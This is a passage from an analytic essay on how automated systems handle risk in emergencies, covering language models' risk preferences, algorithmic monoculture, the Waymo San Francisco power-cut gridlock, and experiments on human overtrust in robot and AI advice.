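Current language models mostly behave as though their developers had chosen the aggregate perspective, though there is little evidence that they did. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. A risk-neutral agent switches to the sure amount once it reaches about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral. They suspect that newer models are more inclined to calculate the expected value and follow it.

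However, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and more cautious when choosing for a person (about 8.0) than for itself (9.1). The four leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested with different sums of money also all became more cautious as the sums rose from $10 to $10 million. From the aggregate perspective, there is no reason for this added caution if a developer's system will face many independent choices of the same size. But a model answering one prompt usually can't tell how many other copies face the same choice. The tests used even odds, and the stakes were mostly tokens or money, so they don't show how the models would choose when lives are at risk.

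### Rules that existed before the software

One objection to Thoma's argument is that institutions have long made choices for many cases at once. She says that nobody previously faced such a choice in many of the areas where artificial agents might take over. That is true of drivers in unavoidable crashes, but less true of emergency medicine, where START and New York's ventilator guideline set rules for thousands of patients.

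Thoma would reply that such rules only partly constrain people, who have little time to think in an emergency and often have a good excuse for departing from the guidelines. Software leaves less room for such departures. In triage, then, the conflict between what is right in a single case and what is right as a policy existed before software, but people on the scene used to soften it by using their own judgment.

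She also accepts that even an individual may have reason to be risk-neutral if they face the same kind of risk very often. A dispatcher who makes a hundred small gambles a month is in much the same position as a designer, because both control many independent cases.

On this reasoning, a company that sells its rescue software to one small town might reasonably make it cautious, while a company with a thousand customers should make it gamble. The people trapped at Accident 1 could fairly ask why their rescue should depend on how many customers the company has.

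The best answer is that the same number of lives are at stake whether people or software decide. If a hundred coordinators each choose the certain rescue, they save 100 people, when the uncertain one would have saved about 150. This loss occurred before software made these decisions, but no single person could have prevented it. Because a software designer can prevent it, she has a reason to act that none of the coordinators had.

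### Samuelson's repeated bets

The rescue example resembles a puzzle that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1963. He had offered colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent if the colleague would have refused a single toss no matter how much he had already won or lost.

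Suppose one person controls all hundred rescues and, in any single case, prefers the certain rescue to the gamble, no matter how many people the team has already saved. She will prefer the certain rescue in the hundredth case whatever happens in the first 99, so she should prefer 99 gambles followed by a certain rescue to a hundred gambles. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth case, then the ninety-eighth, and so on back to the first. She should therefore prefer a hundred certain rescues to a hundred gambles, even though the gambles would almost certainly save more people.

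Thoma points out that nobody in her example needs to be inconsistent, because the coordinator decides one case at a time and the designer decides all hundred together. Samuelson's charge therefore applies to neither of them, but this doesn't settle whose judgement the machine should follow. Thoma noted in the abstract for a talk on the subject that standard theory rules out this combination of attitudes without identifying which one needs to change.

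People who feel sure about the hundred cases could use Samuelson's argument in reverse and conclude that caution in the single case was a mistake. That would remove the dilemma, because the coordinator's judgement would no longer be worth copying.

Someone could avoid this conclusion by becoming less cautious as more people are saved. Suppose she values a result by the square root of the total number saved. At the start, the certain rescue is worth 1 to her and the gamble about 0.87. Once the team has saved one person, the certain rescue is worth about 1.41 and the gamble 1.5, so she gambles. Her choices are consistent, but they imply that saving a person matters less if the team has already saved somebody else, which is hard to accept if every life counts the same.

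### Can a policy be cautious?

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows caution without making later lives count for less. On her view, a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If a gamble has a probability $p$ of its better outcome, its value is

$$V=\text{worse outcome}+r(p)\times(\text{better outcome}-\text{worse outcome}),$$

where $r(p)$ is the weight that the person gives to that probability. A risk-neutral person has $r(p)=p$. A cautious person might have $r(p)=p^2$, so that a 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.25.

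With that weighting, the single gamble is worth $0.25\times 3=0.75$ lives, and the certain rescue is worth 1. For a hundred independent gambles, the weighting applies to the chance of reaching each possible total, which makes the whole package worth about 142 lives, compared with 100 for a hundred certain rescues. The same person can therefore choose the certain rescue when there is one case and the gambles when there are a hundred. Samuelson's argument fails against her because she evaluates all the possible totals together rather than judging one case at a time.

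If one fault decides every case, the hundred gambles save either 300 people or no one. Using the same weighting, she values them at $0.25\times 300=75$ lives, so she takes the hundred certain rescues. A risk-neutral designer would still gamble, because the average is still 150. Anyone who gives a 50% chance a weight of less than a third will also choose the certain rescues. A cautious policy is therefore much easier to defend when the cases share a fault than when they are independent.

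Buchak has also argued that someone who chooses for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Thoma mentions this as an attractive principle for machines that act for individuals. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' summary, the principle also covers choices made for several people at once, so it could apply to a designer. A designer who followed it would favour the certain rescues when all the cases share a fault, but it isn't clear that the people in the accidents would want this.

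### The people in the accidents

Suppose four people know that one of them will be at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, but not who will be where. If the team always takes the certain rescue, each has a 25% chance of survival. If it always gambles, each has a 37.5% chance (three-quarters of 50%). Each person either survives or dies, so even a very cautious person considering only their own survival should prefer the higher chance.

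This is a strong argument for the gamble, whether there is one case or a hundred. It holds even when all the cases share a fault, because each person's chance is still 37.5%. Any remaining reason to avoid a shared failure must rest on something other than individual chances, such as the harm to a region that loses everyone at once.

But people often have some idea of where they will be in an emergency. Suppose the rescues sure to succeed are usually in villages, where one car has left the road, and the gambles are usually in a city. Villagers have good reason to object to a rule that always sends the team to the city, and applying the rule more often only increases the number of villagers left without help.

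Contractualists, who think a choice must be justifiable to each affected person separately, could object even without that pattern. The person at Accident 1 would certainly be rescued if the team went there, while each person at Accident 2 would have only a 50% chance, so the person at Accident 1 has the strongest individual claim. This comparison is the same in all hundred cases, so repetition gives no reason to change the choice. Following this view would mean 50 more deaths on average, which many people will find too many.

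A lottery offers a compromise. Thoma notes in her talk on the problem that it could give everyone in a case like this the same chance of survival, though she sets the option aside to concentrate on risk. The team would go to Accident 1 with a probability of one-third and to Accident 2 otherwise, which gives each of the four people a one-in-three chance. Over a hundred cases, this saves about 133 people on average, compared with 150 for always gambling and 100 for always taking the certain rescue. A coordinator with only minutes to decide is unlikely to draw lots, but software could do it instantly and keep a record of each draw.

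## Does relying on one system everywhere make its mistakes more harmful?

The hundred rescues had a single designer who could weigh the total. In practice, hospitals and ambulance services choose their software separately, and each may have good reason to buy the product its neighbours already use. If they all do, the result is algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone uses the same algorithm to make a particular kind of decision. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

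In the comparison, monoculture did harm when something broke, because one radio fault ruined every gamble at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing breaks, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaced.

### A better algorithm and worse choices

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can draw up its own list or buy a more accurate one from a vendor, who sells the same list to both firms.

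Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own list puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor's list does so 59.5% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a list becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of the person a firm hires is then as follows:

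| | Other firm uses its own list | Other firm buys the list |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own list | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| This firm buys the list | 2.272 | 2.233 |

Each firm does better by buying the list, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it, and each ends up with 2.233 instead of the 2.241 it would have had if neither had bought it.

When both firms use the same list, whichever chooses second takes the second name, and a mistake in the list can spoil both choices. With separate lists, the second firm uses its own ranking of the remaining candidates and may find someone good whom the first firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people. Under the conditions they identify, the committee should hire its first choice, then meet again the next day and make a new ranking instead of hiring the runner-up.

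The loss here is only about 0.4%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average falls from .552 to .551. The effect disappears if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own judgement, and it never occurs under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, under fairly broad conditions, firms that choose their lists selfishly still get at least half of the best total available to them. That guarantee may reassure an employer, but it would be less reassuring for a rescue service, because it would allow for saving only half of the people who could have been saved.

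Two hospitals that each have one free burns bed and choose from the same casualties are in a similar position, although none of this work is about emergencies. If there is time for both to assess a casualty separately, one may catch what the other missed.

### Failing the same people

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, raise a different complaint, about the people a system turns away. They claim that a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not thereby wrong the others. Her rule is arbitrary, in that it doesn't serve her own aims, but other managers have different quirks. If one program replaces a thousand managers, however, its quirk shuts the same people out of a large part of the job market. They think that a harm this large must be justified, and that an arbitrary rule can't justify it.

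Standard fairness tests may not reveal the problem, because most compare groups. A program could reject equal shares of men and women and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman would therefore make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, and worry less about removing every quirk.

Their claim about shoelaces applies to employers and lenders, who are mostly free to choose badly. They make an exception where people have some other right to a non-arbitrary decision, as in criminal justice. Patients presumably have such a right too, so an ambulance service that refused one caller for an arbitrary reason would wrong her even if every other service would have helped her.

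People in emergencies also seldom apply to ten places, but they may pass through several checks, such as a chatbot, then a telephone helpline, then a nurse at the hospital door. Suppose the chatbot and the helpline each miss 10% of emergencies. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they run on the same model and fail on the same people, together they miss 10%, the same as the chatbot alone.

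Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation and offer a way to measure it. If $f_i$ is the failure rate of system $i$, the measure is

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_k}.$$

A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. When the chatbot and the helpline miss the same cases, $H$ is $0.1/(0.1\times0.1)=10$.

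The researchers then trained models on credit and census records to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally made mistakes about the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. The overlap in mistakes was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, which supports Creel and Hellman's point about fairness tests.

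Results were less clear for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs, models that shared a foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. So if a hospital learns that its triage tool and helpline use the same foundation model, it would still have to test both on the same cases to find out how much their failures overlap.

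Even then, an overlap can be hard to interpret, because two systems may both fail on a case that is simply difficult. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models vanished, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a flaw that all the models share would look like a hard question. The cause makes no difference to a patient whom both systems miss, but it does affect the remedy. A second, unrelated program can catch an illness that the first misses because of a flaw, but not one that the available facts don't reveal.

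Developers can sometimes create variety among models without collecting more data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that retraining a model on the same records with different random settings can help if chance in the training process caused the failures. It doesn't help if the records omit a type of patient. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and every model trained on that sample may miss the condition. With 5,000 records, the chance is below 1%.

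### Someone has to go without

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the case against monoculture is weaker than it looks. Raghavan, who also worked on the two-firm model, is partly reconsidering an earlier criticism. The paper mainly argues that rejection by one firm's algorithm doesn't mean rejection by every firm's. This holds when firms fill a fixed number of places from a ranking, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the remaining candidates.

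Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 going first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, they both use the same one of six possible rankings, and C is not hired in the two that put C last.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are $6\times6=36$ possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires A in two of its six rankings. C then misses out if Firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in three of its six rankings, so C misses out in $2\times3=6$ of these pairs. C misses out in another six pairs when Firm 1 hires B. In total, C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, the same one-third chance as before.

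The equality arises because there are three people and two jobs, and nothing distinguishes the candidates in advance. Two different algorithms are unlikely to both rank C last, but C also misses out if both rank C second and each ranks a different person first.

With more information about the algorithms, the answer can go either way. Suppose every available algorithm is so biased that it ranks all the members of some group at the bottom. If employers all share one, an entire group could be left without jobs, while a mixture of algorithms might give somebody from every group a job. If no available algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no entire group is excluded, but a mixture could still exclude one by chance. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is clearly more realistic.

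Sharing a system can still affect some people more than others. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) models students who apply to several colleges with fixed numbers of places. When the colleges' scores for one group agree more closely, more students overall get their first choice, but members of that group are more likely to get no place. Something similar could happen if hospitals used one program to score patients with electronic records and assessed everyone else in person. A patient with a misleading record would get the same low score at every hospital, while a patient without a record, such as a tourist, would get a fresh assessment at each.

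Critics can also appeal to the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified. This reply is weaker for patients, since two people can be equally sick and equally likely to recover. But a shared rule can include a lottery for such cases, as New York's ventilator rule did, so Broome's principle supports randomness more than having many different rules.

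### What a shared system fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture can waste information. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates compete for jobs, and firms see only noisy estimates of how good each candidate is. Firms that shared a single estimate hired worse people than firms with separate estimates. The best results came when every firm used an ensemble, which averaged all the separate estimates. Sharing the ensemble did no harm because it already contained every firm's information.

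They doubt that ensembles will always be practical, because somebody has to collect every firm's data and judgements, which may cost more than it is worth. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between systems. If $k$ systems have a common error with variance $c$ and independent errors with variance $d$, the error of their average has variance

$$c+\frac{d}{k}.$$

Adding more systems shrinks the second term but does not change the first. Ten triage tools that all rely on the SOFA score would share its weaknesses, and so would their average. Averaging can also obscure a disagreement about values. Combining a ranking that puts the sickest patients first with one that puts those most likely to survive first produces an order of priority that nobody has defended.

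For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared system is that it may stop people from learning. If everyone follows its recommendations, nobody finds out about the options it doesn't recommend. They prove that when people always pick whatever currently looks best, several groups that learn separately will, given enough time, identify the better of two options more often than one group that pools its experience. They add that a little experimentation, or a few users who ignore the advice, can solve much of the problem.

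Experimentation is harder to defend when the passed-over option is a patient, but the New York ventilator rule shows how using one rule everywhere can hide its mistakes. Walsh and colleagues could find the rule's mistakes only because the hospitals hadn't applied it. If every hospital in the state had, most of the patients taken off ventilators under the rule would probably have died, and their deaths would have made the rule's selections look correct.

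### Ventilators and referrals

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, so applying their argument to emergencies is an inference, not one of their findings. The argument fits ventilators fairly well. If 15 patients need a ventilator and there are only 10, any rule that uses all 10 leaves 5 patients without one. A shared mistake changes which 5 go without. It can cause deaths by passing over patients whom a ventilator would have saved, but each ventilator it wrongly denies to one patient goes to another.

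Even this is strictly true only at a single moment. Over several days, as in the New York simulation, the choice of who gets a ventilator affects how soon the next one becomes available.

Advice about going to hospital depends on a threshold instead of a fixed number of places. A tool that refers everyone above a certain level of risk can miss any number of emergencies, and nobody else benefits when it misses one. Hedden and Raghavan accept the equivalent point for hiring. If every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed mark, an applicant would have a better chance of finding a job with many algorithms than with one. They set this case aside because it assumes that the number of jobs can grow, but the number of hospital referrals can grow, at least until the hospitals are full.

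Sharing a tool doesn't always lead to more missed emergencies. Suppose ten regions each have 1,000 emergencies a year, and any triage program has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes it miss half the emergencies it handles. With ten separate programs, the regions miss an average of 500 emergencies a year in total. With one shared program, there is a 10% chance that they miss 5,000 and a 90% chance that they miss none, so the average is still 500. With separate programs, the fault is almost certain not to affect every region, but there is about a 65% chance that it affects at least one.

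The average harm does rise if people get second opinions. In the chatbot and helpline example, identical errors led to ten times as many misses as independent errors.

A widespread failure can also do more harm per person than a local one. If one region's program becomes too cautious and fills emergency departments with healthy people, ambulances can take some patients to the next region. But if every region uses the same program, the neighbouring hospitals will be full too. A tool as widely used as ChatGPT Health could have this effect across a whole country. Hospitals would then have to ration a fixed supply of beds because the program had referred too many people.

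### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 clearly showed many copies of one system reacting alike. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped mid-ride. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

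Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. With so many lights out at once, requests surged and a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

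Asking for confirmation is sensible for a single car, which loses only a few moments, but many cars can send requests faster than people can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 12 requests a minute. The queue stays short if ten requests arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, it grows by 18 a minute. After ten minutes, 180 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Each request is reasonable, but together the waiting cars block the road. Thoma's rescue example leaves out this effect.

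A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. It suggested that these jams could be hard to clear if the company treated each car as independent, because some cars may have to move before others can.

The case is limited evidence against monoculture. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, and it gives no figures for how many requests its cars made or how long they waited. Variety might not have helped much. Five taxi companies with different programs would have had separate queues, but all five queues would have grown if the companies had been equally cautious and equally short of staff.

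### Finding a fault and repairing it

Waymo's response also shows the main advantage of having one system, which is that every car can be corrected quickly. Within three days, the company announced a fleet-wide update that would tell the cars about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A city's human drivers could not all learn a lesson that quickly. But an update can also introduce a new mistake into every car, which is a reason to release it to a small part of the fleet first.

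A repair also fixes only the fault that somebody has found. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could bring down phone networks and block roads as well as cutting the power, and every car would face these conditions for the first time on the same day.

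Shared systems can also make faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when everyone uses one algorithm, an auditor can trace unequal results directly to its ranking, whereas with many algorithms the results depend on how they interact, and even on which firm chooses first. Miller and colleagues' findings about the SOFA score, for example, counted against three states' rationing systems at once. On the other hand, a fault that affects everyone equally gives investigators no contrast to work from, as they would have if ten regions used different programs and one region's patients did unusually badly.

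Consistency is another argument for using one system everywhere. Two people with the same symptoms should not get different advice because they live on opposite sides of a county border. This is a strong argument for sharing value judgements, such as the cost ratio, but a much weaker one for sharing predictions. If two regions disagree about how likely a patient is to be having a heart attack, at least one of them is wrong, and making them agree might only spread the error.

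Emergency services could therefore agree on one ratio and still use different predictive models. An independent model would be most useful as a second check on people advised to stay at home on the basis of the first, because a miss there would otherwise go unnoticed. The second check would also refer some healthy people to hospital, so the agreed ratio should apply to the two checks together. Models from different companies may have been trained on the same records, so the services would need to test whether the second model catches what the first one misses.

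## Does human oversight correct the machine when time is short?

A person is the most common second check on a machine. A nurse can overrule a triage score, a commander can reject a target, and someone in a burning building can ignore directions from a loudspeaker. People can also notice things the system was not built to detect.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner argues for robots that could adapt their guidance as an emergency develops. He cites the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when announcements told people who were leaving to go back to their desks. The example is an equally good argument for letting people disobey, since anyone who could see the other tower burning had information the announcements didn't reflect.

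People can also wrongly reject a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm, while automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against one's own evidence or judgement. Air defence has examples of both. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

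Human oversight works only if people can tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice in the time they have. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have saved the airliner.

### The robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot out of a building. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. According to *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, the robot took some volunteers into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice.

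The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through, and all 26 followed the robot.

This may have been reasonable, because the back exit could have been safer, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still have good information about a fire. People's behavior in the smaller exploratory tests is harder to justify. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most still didn't leave by the safe route they already knew. But each of these tests involved very few people, since only 42 took part in the whole project.

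Robinette and colleagues had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed, as people had in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. They suspect that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. That is plausible, but the simulations may have differed from the smoke experiment in other ways.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm around unsuspecting participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. With 112 participants, this is better evidence that people comply with robots in an alarm, though complying is a mistake only if the robot is wrong. Wagner also warns that laboratory results may not show how people behave in a real emergency.

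One common proposal is to make machines explain their advice. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot, even when the crowd was going another way. This is useful when the robot is right, but it also makes a bad instruction more persuasive.

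### Advice about whether to fire

The people in the smoke were looking after themselves, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. By contrast, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants final responsibility for a decision, with a robot advising them.

The participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had. The robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but not that its opinions were random.

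When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% in an online version with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. They reversed their decisions on whether to fire about as often as they reversed their answers.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online version, participants deferred to a humanoid robot 68% of the time and to a machine that displayed only text 65% of the time. Their initial confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, people who kept their answers were initially 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who deferred.

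Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked. The extra time didn't help much, because the symbol they needed had disappeared and there was nothing in the image itself to check.

The participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they had no way of knowing that the robot disagreed with them too often. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect a perfect adviser to disagree in about three trials out of 12, and the robot disagreed in about six. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't imitate real military procedures. Their results apply better to any decision people make with weak evidence and no feedback, as is often the case in emergencies.

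Horowitz and Kahn gave a different task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

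The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The curve therefore shows how much people rely on AI, not how often it misleads them. On average, respondents identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice, even random advice, so much of this reliance may have been sensible.

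Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often (6.5% against 11.6% in the paper's main comparison, and 14% against 23% in its summary statistics). They changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5%) than when they were told it was still being tested (4.6%). The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public.

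The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they can't prove it. Skill may also explain it, since the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%. The cadets therefore had better reason to trust their own judgment. It was reasonable to give more weight to an adviser labelled as well tested, but such a label protects a supervisor only as far as the testing behind it is sound. Relying on the label didn't help here, because that adviser was also right or wrong at random.

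The adviser in each of these experiments was a robot or an unspecified algorithm that gave a short verdict. A language model can also argue for its verdict and answer objections. Nayyar and colleagues' result suggests this would make people more likely to comply, but a robot's explanation in a simulated corridor is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to a chatbot.

### How much does the person add?

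Someone who stands up to the machine doesn't necessarily improve the decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes. Let $Y$ be the system's recommendation and $X$ the person's choice. The measure is

$$\text{contribution}=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)},\qquad H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

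$H(X)$ is the entropy of the choice, or how uncertain an observer is about it before knowing the recommendation. $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The contribution is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the choice and 1 if the choice is independent of the recommendation.

Suppose a program recommends an ambulance for half of all callers, and a dispatcher makes the final decision. If she always agrees with the program, her contribution is 0. If she overrules it in one case out of ten, equally often in both directions, $H(X)$ is 1 and

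$$H(X\mid Y)=-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47,$$

so her contribution is 47%. If she overrules it in one case out of a hundred, it is 8%.

The measure doesn't show whether a dispatcher was right to overrule the program. A dispatcher who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who carefully checked every case and found the program right each time would score 0%, the same as a colleague who approved everything without looking. A manager could distinguish the careful dispatcher from the careless colleague by including a few recommendations known to be wrong and seeing who caught them.

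Douer and Meyer tried the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged whether an item was defective from the height of a rectangle, with help from a red or green light. The researchers controlled how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. Converting their results into approximate percentages of correct answers gives this table:

| Best the person could do alone | System alone | Both together | Ideal contribution | Actual contribution |
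|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 71% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 84% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 90% | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, the students made the decisions worse. The system was so much better than they were that they should nearly always have followed it, but they kept overruling it, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right. This was the opposite of what Holbrook and colleagues' participants did.

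Oversight worked best in the last row, where an accurate person and an equally accurate system did better together than either did alone. The light and the rectangle gave separate evidence, so evidence from one could correct a mistake based on the other.

Many governments and campaigners want meaningful human control over automated weapons and other dangerous systems, which means that people can understand, contest and answer for what a system does, as well as formally approve it. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee this, because someone much less capable than the machine will contribute little if she uses it well and may do harm if she uses it badly.

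Their experiment included no unexpected cases, though. Every item was a rectangle from one of two known groups, and the light was equally reliable throughout. The best argument for human oversight concerns cases that the designers never foresaw, such as a new disease that keeps patients on ventilators for longer than influenza does. A supervisor who normally performs worse than the machine could still be worth having when its assumptions fail, but she would need to recognise that they had failed. None of these experiments tested that ability.

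### Errors that come back

The students' ratings of their own contribution matched the measured values fairly well, which suggests that people can tell how much they are deferring to a machine. They may be worse at noticing that it has changed their judgement.

In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) describe experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified people's biases, and people who interacted with the systems became more biased in turn. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with one another, and participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. According to the news site The Debrief, they were less easily influenced when they thought the judgements came from another person. The site also quotes Glickman as saying that accurate AI improved people's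 judgement, so the same process can spread good habits.

A hypothetical example shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose nurses classify a certain ambiguous complaint as non-urgent 55% of the time. A program trained to give their most likely answer will classify it as non-urgent every time. If the nurses then defer to the program in a fifth of the cases where they would have disagreed, their own rate rises to 64%. If that becomes their habit, and they again defer in a fifth of the remaining cases, it rises to 71%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patients.

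Checking the nurses' decisions against what happened to the patients would expose the drift. If the program were instead retrained on those decisions, agreement between the program and its users would appear to rise, which would hide the drift.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that errors spread in this way is weaker. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) looked for such evidence on Metaculus, a forecasting website. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Taken at face value, that figure means averaging the three models is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

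But the figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two excellent forecasters both gave a 70% chance to something that didn't happen, they would count as making the same error, even if neither made a mistake. Jo and colleagues' point about difficult exam questions applies here too.

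Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the human crowd's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the truth. After he allowed for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved only about 0.2 of a point towards the models for every ten percentage points between their forecasts. The margin of error ran from 0.7 of a point towards the models to 0.3 of a point away from them.

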